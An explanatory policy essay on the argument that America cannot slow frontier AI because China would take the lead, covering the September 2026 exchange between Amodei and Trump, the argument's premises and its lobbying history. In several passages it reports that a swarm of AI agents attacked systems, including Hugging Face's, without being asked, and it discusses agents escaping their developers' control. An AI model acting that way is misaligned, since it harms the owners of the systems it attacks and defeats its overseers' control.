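# "We cannot let China win" as an argument against slowing frontier AI

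## What is the argument that America cannot let China win?

"We cannot let China win" is an argument against slowing the development of advanced artificial intelligence in the United States. People who make it can accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that if America held back, China would carry on and end up ahead. The argument depends on a *rival-lead claim*, which is a claim that a given act of restraint would let a rival country gain or keep the lead in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American worry about losing such a race goes back to 2017, and companies were using it against regulation by 2018. In September 2026, the president used the argument to answer the head of a leading AI company.

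### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building better AI systems. Researchers call this automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement when the improved systems go on to build still better ones. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of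 hijacked machines.

His remedy was *pacing*, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on safety.

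Donald Trump replied within two days, speaking to reporters at his resort in Doonbeg (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "Whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On the Monday he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

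The argument about China was one of two that Trump made that week. He also called the whole scare "a hoax" and told an audience that robots were not going to take over the world. If that is right, nobody should slow down to avoid the danger, whatever China does. The Straits Times also reports a third argument, from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks complained that companies frightened of their own models could hold them back without anyone's permission, and that they really wanted rules that would hurt newer competitors. The argument about China is different because it can persuade people who think the danger is real.

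Amodei partly accepts this argument. He wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as WYSO reports, and he wants to keep American *export controls*, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Both men want America to lead, but they disagree about whether it can slow down and stay ahead.

### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

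*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering legal questions and operating a computer, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of *compute*, the computing power available to train, test and run AI models. Advanced chips supply most of this compute.

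The main AI developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes China's developers as a mix of large technology firms, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), and a handful of startups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of these Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly sixteen times China's computing power.

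A country's *lead* is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, usually stated as the number of months the follower needs to match them. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months ago. MTS Live's *America First* even calls the United States the only country that can produce a frontier model. That is nearly true by definition if "frontier" means the very best and the lead is real.

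### What "slowing" can mean

The word covers measures that have little in common except that someone objects to them on account of China.

A *pause* is a temporary stop, normally of training, and people could go on using existing models during it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports a small one already under way at Anthropic, which has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller experiments at the company continue, so the finished model may be delayed by less time than the training run. The opposite extreme is the permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts with Amodei's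 milder plans.

A *cap* lets the work continue but restricts what goes into it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives two examples: limits on the compute a company may use, and limits on using AI to automate AI research. Amodei proposed a limit of the second kind in a sequel to his essay on 30 November. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He prefers *capability thresholds* to compute caps. These are levels of dangerous ability, set by a government agency, at which a company must show matching progress on safety before it trains or deploys anything stronger.

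Under *delayed release*, a company builds the model at full speed but keeps it from the public for longer while it runs tests. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. The Trump administration has done something similar. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. The Straits Times notes that the administration had to use export-control law because no AI safety law existed for the purpose.

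Lastly, a *legal duty* may slow a company a lot or hardly at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains that the best-known American bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require the largest developers to do things like disclose the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. Such disclosure takes paperwork but doesn't delay training, and an audit can run alongside training without delaying it either. But if the auditor finds a problem and a regulator has the power to block the model, as Amodei now wants, the audit can lead to a pause of unknown length.

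Someone who says that America cannot slow down because of China has not yet said which of these measures to reject.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capability in question gives a large and lasting advantage to whoever has it first.
2. The rival is close enough for the proposed delay to hand it the lead.
3. The rival would not slow down in turn.
4. The rival's lead would do more harm than the delay would prevent.
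5. No cheaper means would protect the lead.

Therefore the government, or the company, should reject the measure.

Nobody in the September exchange laid the argument out this way. Trump's four words amount to the first premise, and listeners have to supply the other four. But if the premises are true, the reasoning is good. Even someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people ought to oppose the delay if they accept all five premises.

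An everyday example shows how much the argument depends on each premise. Two traders are driving food vans to a seaside town. The council will give the only good pitch on the seafront to whichever van arrives first, for the whole summer. The brakes on the leading van have begun to grind, and the driver's partner wants to pull over for ten minutes to look at them. The driver says they can't, because the other van will get the pitch.

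The driver may be right, but only if several conditions hold. The winner has to keep the pitch for the summer, because if the council reassigns it every morning, coming second costs only a day's takings. The other van has to be less than ten minutes behind, and it has to keep going when he stops. If the other driver doesn't know the road and has been following his tail lights, he may well stop too. Losing the pitch has to be worse than the accident that checking the brakes might prevent. And there has to be no easier way to secure the pitch, such as sending a friend ahead by train. If any one of these conditions fails, "the other van will get the pitch" is not a good enough reason to drive on. He would then need a different reason, such as that the brakes are probably fine or that the verge is a dangerous place to park.

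The driver also can't settle the question for the whole journey by saying that he is in a race. If he is twenty minutes ahead, he can stop for a ten-minute check without losing his lead, but not for an hour at a garage. If the fault is an empty washer bottle, getting the pitch probably matters more than fixing it. If the van behind him breaks down and the next is two hours back, the answer changes because he has a different rival. Similarly, each premise of the argument about AI concerns a particular capability, delay and rival.

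Being first matters much more for some AI capabilities than for others. A system that could disable another country's defences in a week is worth far more to whoever has it first than one that drafts better contracts. Strategists call the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means: on which capabilities, by how much, for how long, and how a small advantage in a model becomes military domination. An advocate of the argument has to answer those questions for the capability that the measure would hold back.

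The argument assumes that slowing down would set American developers back by more than their lead over China. Sacks put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", in a remark that 80,000 Hours quotes. If American developers work at a fraction *s* of their full speed for *T* months while the rival's speed stays the same, the lead shrinks by (1 − *s*) × *T* months. A three-month pause therefore shortens the lead by three months, as does half a year at half speed, while an audit that runs alongside training doesn't shorten it at all. The premise is true only when the reduction is larger than the lead. Amodei's rule that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, rests on the same comparison.

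The sum assumed that China's speed does not depend on America's. According to ChinaTalk, the common intuition is that if America slowed down, China would continue at more or less the same rate until it took the lead. This could be wrong in two ways. China's government or companies might choose to slow down, for their own reasons or under an agreement. Or they might slow down without choosing to, because they had less to follow. ChinaTalk calls the ways a follower saves effort by staying near the leader *drafting*, a cycling term for riding close behind someone to meet less wind. These ways of saving effort include *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), reading published ideas, buying similar training data more cheaply, and theft. Evidence that Beijing does not want to slow down, such as its foreign ministry accusing Amodei of "fearmongering", therefore supports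 only part of the assumption.

Amodei's essay describes both the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and the danger of *loss of control*, which means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Since nobody knows for certain what a delay would do, comparing these harms has to include probabilities. Let *p* be the amount by which the delay raises the chance of a Chinese lead, and *H* the harm of that lead. Let *q* be the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of an AI disaster, and *D* the harm of the disaster. The argument works only if *pH* is greater than *qD*. Even a catastrophic harm may add little to this comparison if the delay would barely change its probability. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe could therefore still favour the delay, and someone terrified of losing control of AI could still oppose it.

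The argument assumes that America can't protect its lead with less danger than it would accept by refusing to slow down, namely whatever danger the delay would have removed. The obvious alternatives are to slow China through tighter export controls, measures against distillation, and better security against spies. Anthropic has claimed that if the United States and its allies stopped the evasion of export controls and the distillation of American models, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Several people in Washington told Qian that they wanted such measures so that America would be far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down. An advocate of the argument has to explain why these measures would fail, or why they would not be enough for the delay in question.

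### One side slowing, or both

The van driver could also ring the other driver and suggest that they both stop at the next service station. His partner could reasonably be irritated if he answered this idea, too, with "the other van will get the pitch", since both vans would be stopping.

*Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. A supporter of a pause proposes that America negotiate an agreement with China that both sides could inspect and enforce. The opponent replies that China would destroy America if America paused alone. The supporter keeps explaining that the pause would bind both countries, and the opponent keeps giving the same reply until the opponent's microphone cuts out.

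Between the interruptions, the supporter lists objections that the opponent could have raised. China might refuse to agree, or it might sign and then cheat. Two other objections have nothing to do with China: a pause might deprive the world of the benefits of better AI, or damage the business built on today's chatbots. The supporter answers each one, proposing, for example, mutual monitoring of data centres to address cheating, and a halt only to new training so that existing chatbots can keep running. Whether or not these answers are good, the third premise as it stands doesn't apply to a *mutual* slowdown, because the deal would require the rival to slow down too. The opponent would have to argue instead that the rival would never sign, or that it would break the agreement without anyone noticing in time. Those claims need different evidence from the claim that China would race ahead if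 America stopped alone. For example, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that Beijing would reject any deal that left it permanently in second place, which is an objection to some agreements but not to others.

The dialogue is satire, and its opponent is easy to refute. Alexander's supporter also says that "almost nobody" wants a *unilateral* pause, one that binds only the side that adopts it. That claim was harder to maintain by November 2026, when Alexander himself was writing against people who did want one. He named their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a definition of SURA that includes the view that a country worried about AI should ban or heavily restrict progress even if it expects others, such as China, to keep racing. The five premises apply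 fully against that view.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a middle case, in which one company pauses alone and resumes if the others do not follow. During the pause, the company moves its researchers to safety work and products. Irving is writing about companies, but a country could try the same thing. The length of the trial would limit how much of its lead the country lost, and the trial would produce some evidence about whether the rival slows down in turn. Irving concedes that this evidence might be ambiguous and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

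People on every side blur these cases. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason against America pausing alone, but not against a pause that the authoritarian states have joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked Amodei to say whether he would still object if the pause included every relevant party, and if so, to rest his case on his other reasons.

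Trump's reply in Doonbeg has the same gap. Amodei had proposed three steps to him. The first, evaluators inside the companies, need not delay anything. The second would slow only the democracies, and "Whoever wins AI, wins" is an answer to it if the other four premises hold. The third would also slow China. To reject it, Trump would have to argue that Beijing would refuse the deal or cheat on it, or that the deal would be bad even if it held.

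## Who has used the argument, and against which measures?

Trump was repeating an argument that American companies and officials had been making for nine years. They had used it against limits on facial recognition, safety tests and state laws, and more recently against people who don't want a data centre near their homes.

### From China's plan to California's bill, 2017–2024

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the plan aimed to make China the world's "primary" AI leader by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. The plan also cited a lack of "high-end chips" as one reason China was behind. Americans in defence and technology took notice. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article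 in The Atlantic that placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

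Unlike Booz Allen and Altman, Mark Zuckerberg used the argument against a possible law. He testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. Congress passed no such restriction, though it often fails to pass privacy laws even without this argument.

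Researchers worried about this rhetoric almost as soon as it began. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even if there was no real race. They also saw some basis for such talk, since China and other states were announcing ambitious goals.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has money in AI companies, wrote in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". President Biden still signed an executive order later that year requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. According to Responsible Statecraft, Andreessen says that policymakers in Washington favour regulating AI until he brings up China, and then they say that "we need to beat the Chinese".

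In 2024, opponents used the argument against a serious state bill for the first time. California's SB 1047 would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated reason, which had nothing to do with China, was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. It would be a stretch to credit the veto to the argument about China.

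### The moratorium and the Action Plan, 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and sells to the Pentagon. The advertisement read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a code linking to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang was asking for action more than objecting to any particular measure.

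Trump had already done one thing the industry wanted when he revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks stated the argument's second and third premises, that the race was close and that China might not impose similar rules, more explicitly than most people who use it. He didn't say how much a duty to file safety reports had delayed anyone.

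The biggest campaign came that spring, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This proposal was called a moratorium, but by September 2026 the word meant a halt to AI development, so someone could support one moratorium and oppose the other. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes supporters of the ban on state enforcement. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the proposal's main champion in the Senate, said when he announced a hearing that May that America would beat China through innovation, not European-style rules. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran its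 own Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China.

The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz in the majority, even though a well-funded campaign had invoked China to support it. The vote is a counterexample to a claim by Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, who told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

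The White House kept pursuing this aim after the vote. Later in July it published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI rules and buying more AI for the government, above all for the military. OpenAI's advice on the plan had mentioned China more than 30 times, and Transformer found that it invoked China in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since applied similar reasoning to weapons, arguing that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

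Companies and investors also began to spend on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections. It raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Build American AI, a nonprofit allied with the super PAC, campaigns among the general public. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a "dark-money" campaign was paying influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Dark money is political spending by groups that don't disclose their donors, so the influencers' audiences can't easily find out who paid for the message.

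### Johnson and Bessent, September 2026

The day after Amodei published his essay, CNN asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about regulating AI. He answered that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Johnson wanted Congress to invite the companies to a meeting rather than impose an emergency moratorium. Two days later he told reporters that America would lose its edge under a moratorium, but that the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

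These two statements are hard to reconcile. A pause shrinks the lead just as much when a company chooses it as when Congress orders it. If Johnson is happy for every American company to pause voluntarily, his objection to a moratorium can't rest entirely on China. He may think companies know better than Congress when a pause is worth it, which is reasonable, but that is a view about who should decide. As Speaker, he largely controls which bills the House votes on, so his opposition can keep a bill from getting a vote.

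Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles talks with China about AI, had been making the argument all summer. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said that if the Chinese pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". Bloomberg, in *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, interpreted this as aimed at Americans upset about data centres being built near them. Trump had warned in late August that the backlash against these projects risked giving China an advantage.

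A week later Bessent told a House committee that the country needed more open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to compete with China (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). At the same hearing he said that large AI companies must not be allowed to write the rules to suit themselves, and that other countries must not get America's advanced chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also thought that AI companies should be accountable for what they build. So within eight days Bessent had used the race with China to support data centres, open models and chip restrictions, at least one of which restricts American business.

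### Where the evidence comes from

Much of this record comes from Transformer's investigation, which draws on a paper its author was preparing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim (Transformer's editor) and Coleman Snell. They traced the argument through public material such as newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, congressional testimony and OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan. The article adds other outlets' reporting and the views of specialists on Chinese AI policy, and compares what companies said with the contracts they won and the government jobs their former staff took.

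This approach is good for showing that many people used the argument and what they used it for. It can't show how often they used it compared with other arguments, such as those about jobs or free speech, because nobody counted. It also can't show that the argument changed a decision, since a contract that follows a speech about China might have come anyway. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links to Anthropic and also funded some of the research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy.

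In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme. Three beliefs kept coming up among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and one that she calls "AI nationalism".

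Leach defines AI nationalism as the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned the senators against copying China's state-driven regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted them to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted American AI to strengthen democracy. Leach argues that this way of talking makes criticism of the industry seem unpatriotic.

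Only Dally's remark comes close to claiming that a rival would take the lead. Gupta was saying that China regulates badly, and Coons was saying that it has bad values. Coons's point is relevant to how much harm a Chinese lead would do, but not to whether a particular rule would cause one. AI nationalism is therefore a wider category than the argument against slowing down, and finding it in the hearings does not show that the witnesses were making that argument.

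Leach also claims that industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators then took them up, but her quotations don't establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified. The industry's dominance of the witness list is also less clear than she suggests. She says industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them simply as "tech industry". Another five have a second label alongside that one or used to work in the industry. Because she doesn't count how often each theme appeared, her study is best read as a careful description of how people talked at these hearings.

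Other evidence suggests that politicians did not need to learn the argument from companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Abiri's critique of the race to deregulate, finds that Republicans and Democrats agree that America must stay ahead of China but disagree about whether rules would help or hurt. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, concludes that the idea spread largely because officials and policy commentators saw AI as a matter of national security. It attributes to critics the view that commercial interests explain the spread.

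### One premise, opposite policies

Chips are the clearest case. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and added further restrictions in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Part of the reasoning was that the first country to reach AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The Trump administration also wanted to beat China, but by September 2025 it was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but she thought it would be good for the world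 to build its AI on American technology.

People who use the argument disagree about what winning means. If it means reaching AGI first, selling chips to China helps the competitor. Sacks defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and by that definition, every chip Nvidia doesn't sell is a sale that a Chinese chipmaker could make instead.

Worry about China can also support either side of the debate over open models. Werner (2024) pointed out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that when Meta publishes the weights of its best models (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run the model), Chinese developers can build on them. That could be a reason for American companies to stop publishing weights, but Bessent's worry about China led him to conclude that they should publish more.

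A government can provide both military contracts and lighter regulation, though the first requires it to spend more and the second to interfere less. Palantir, which sells data and AI systems to armed forces, and Scale AI both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022.

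Even people who want regulation use the premise. Amy Kremer, a Republican activist who opposes the rapid spread of data centres, called for guardrails to protect children and workers "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). All these people could be right about their own measure, but the premise alone doesn't establish that. Each also has to explain what winning means and how the measure would affect it, and they disagree on those points.

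### How much does self-interest matter?

Critics of the argument often point out who profits from it. AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, says the loudest voices on the AI race have come mainly from technology companies and the defence establishment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. It cites in support Werner's essay and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's investigation, so these critics are not all independent of one another.

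Some of the people who made the argument stood to gain from it. Wang was selling to the Pentagon when he asked for a bigger AI effort, Andreessen had invested in the companies he didn't want the government to regulate, and Altman wanted billions. When people know more than their audience and would make money from being believed, the audience should ask for evidence, and at least one official was right to be suspicious of Altman's "Manhattan Project" claim. These motives are a reason to check how close China is, but China may still be right behind.

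Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has no evident commercial stake in AI, and he has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Biden's senior officials apparently believed this too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that these officials talked publicly about ethics and lost jobs but told reporters on background that keeping ahead of China was what counted. People who repeat a claim without an obvious commercial motive are probably sincere, but they may still be wrong, and officials who brief reporters usually want something.

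Motives can also be mixed. Werner, who thinks the rhetoric is dangerous, suspects that investors and companies selling to the military care mostly about money. But she concludes from Amodei's and Altman's early writings that both really believe the first to build powerful AI will take everything. Anthropic doesn't make chips, so it loses no sales from Amodei's position on them, while Nvidia would lose money under the same policy. If self-interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject Nvidia's case for selling but not Amodei's position, even if nobody had examined what the chips do.

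The charge is just as easy to make against people who want to slow down, and both Sacks and Chinese state media have made it against Anthropic. In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who says that American companies call for a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." He might be right about some companies' motives, but it would still be worth knowing whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

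## How does the argument spread from one dangerous capability to all of them?

Zuckerberg used the argument to defend facial recognition, Cruz to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, and Bessent to defend data centres. People can apply it to so many subjects because it works as a template: *if we do not build X first, China will have X and we will not.* In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI*, X is hacking. Many people in Washington worry that if America lost its edge in AI, China could gain an important advantage in cyber capabilities. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum puts in the whole field at once. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," he says in a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*

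X could be any model, whether it designs better batteries, writes advertising jingles, or even does something no country should want, such as helping a lone extremist create a plague. The sentence sounds just as urgent each time, so the urgency can't come from anything the speaker knows about X.

The words "and we will not" are based on the assumption that the remedy for a rival having X is to have X too. Sometimes it is. If the farmer across the river raises his bank, the next flood will go into your fields, so it makes sense to raise yours too. But if he buys a tiger, buying a second one doesn't make the valley any safer.

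To find out which kind of thing X is, we can ask who would suffer if the rival had it first, and whether having X protects anyone against the rival's X. The form of restraint also matters. A country could decline to build X, build it without releasing it to the public, or guard it by protecting the model from thieves and letting only chosen people use its dangerous functions. In the last two cases, the country still has X.

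### Six capabilities compared

The template works best for finding and exploiting software flaws. Banks, hospitals and power companies around the world run much of the same software, so a flaw that a Chinese model finds could harm Americans directly. Being first also protects people. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in the software that runs a water company's pumps, and the manufacturer writes a fix that the company installs. An attacker whose model finds the same flaw a year later can't use it against that company.

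This only works if the water company installs the fix, and some companies put that off for years. Whoever finds the hole also has to report it, but an intelligence agency might keep quiet in order to use it. And defenders need the tool before attackers have something as good. Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu has promised an equivalent before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027, which would give defenders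 a head start of about ten months.

That is a good reason to want Mythos to exist in America before China has an equivalent. But the ten months are useful only because Anthropic guarded the model. If it had released Mythos to everyone on the first day, attackers would have had it as soon as the water company did. So even this argument for building the model first supports releasing it slowly.

Help with biological weapons is a weaker case. Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon after the cyber ones, and has warned that a model could walk an untrained person through designing, making and releasing a pathogen. The victims could be anyone, including people in China. A government that wants such weapons can already hire biologists, so the new danger comes mainly from individuals and small groups. If one of them uses a Chinese model, having an American model that gives the same advice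 doesn't help.

Building such a model has some defensive value, because a government can test it to learn what the next one may be able to do, and a model that is good at biology can help design vaccines. But defenders can't protect people with anything like a software patch. Amodei himself has argued that biology favours the attacker, because a disease spreads on its own while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people.

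Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that people who download an open model can use it to do harm, including cyberattacks. Suppose a man in Leeds downloads a Chinese model and asks it how to make a pathogen. He would be less dangerous if the Chinese developer had removed that knowledge or kept the weights to itself, but not because an American model could have told him six months earlier. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control, since Xi Jinping called for both in the same speech in July 2026. For American companies, restraint would mostly mean training models to refuse such requests and guarding the versions that don't refuse, and neither would reduce their lead much.

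When X is surveillance, the template becomes "if we do not build mass surveillance first, China will have it and we will not." Many Americans would be happy with that outcome. A Chinese system would mostly watch people in China, who Amodei has conceded are the most likely to suffer from it, and an American system would not help them. China could also use AI to search data stolen from Americans, but the obvious defence is to protect the data. The template fits espionage better, because an intelligence agency that can't read intercepted messages as fast as its rival is at a disadvantage.

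Amodei also fears this capability at home. He describes an AI that infers "the innermost details of every citizen's life" from widely available information, and he thinks current civil liberties law didn't anticipate it. He wants new legal protections against American officials as well as foreign ones. This kind of restraint forbids certain uses of AI, and a law that stops the police from using AI this way needn't delay the training of any model.

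Persuasion is similar in one respect. If China had a model that was extremely good at changing people's minds, it could use it on American voters, and America having such a model too would not make those voters harder to persuade. Researchers might learn to recognise a persuasion campaign by studying the American model, but they could study it in a laboratory without anyone releasing it.

An agent that escapes its developers' control can harm anyone, whoever built it. An American company built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and their American origin did not protect Hugging Face. An advocate could reply that a country with powerful agents could use them to hunt down somebody else's runaway agents. That could work if the country's own agents followed instructions, but the protection would then come from its ability to control agents, and making agents more powerful doesn't by itself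 improve that ability.

Delaying release isn't enough for this capability, because an agent can escape while the developer is still testing it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models inside its own research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Restraint here may mean not building or not running a system, which does reduce a lead. People who want to slow down therefore face a difficulty too, because useful restraint gives up the most ground on a capability where being first offers the least protection.

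Automated AI research is the hardest capability to classify. If China had it first, who suffered would depend on what China used it to make. Having it doesn't directly protect anyone, but it could help a country stay ahead in every other capability. Public release hardly matters, because a company gets the benefits and runs the risks by using the model internally. Restraint would have to limit that internal use, as Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would.

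### Can a developer slow one capability without the others?

A defender of the argument can accept all these differences but say they don't matter in practice. Training a frontier model with more compute makes it better at most things, so developers don't choose its skills one by one. Amodei cites over a decade of evidence that general ability rises predictably with computing power. He points out that within four years AI models have made large gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law as well as in programming. A model that gets better at writing software will usually get better at finding mistakes in it. So a pause in training meant to delay a model that could advise on making a plague would also delay one that could find software flaws, and China might find those flaws first.

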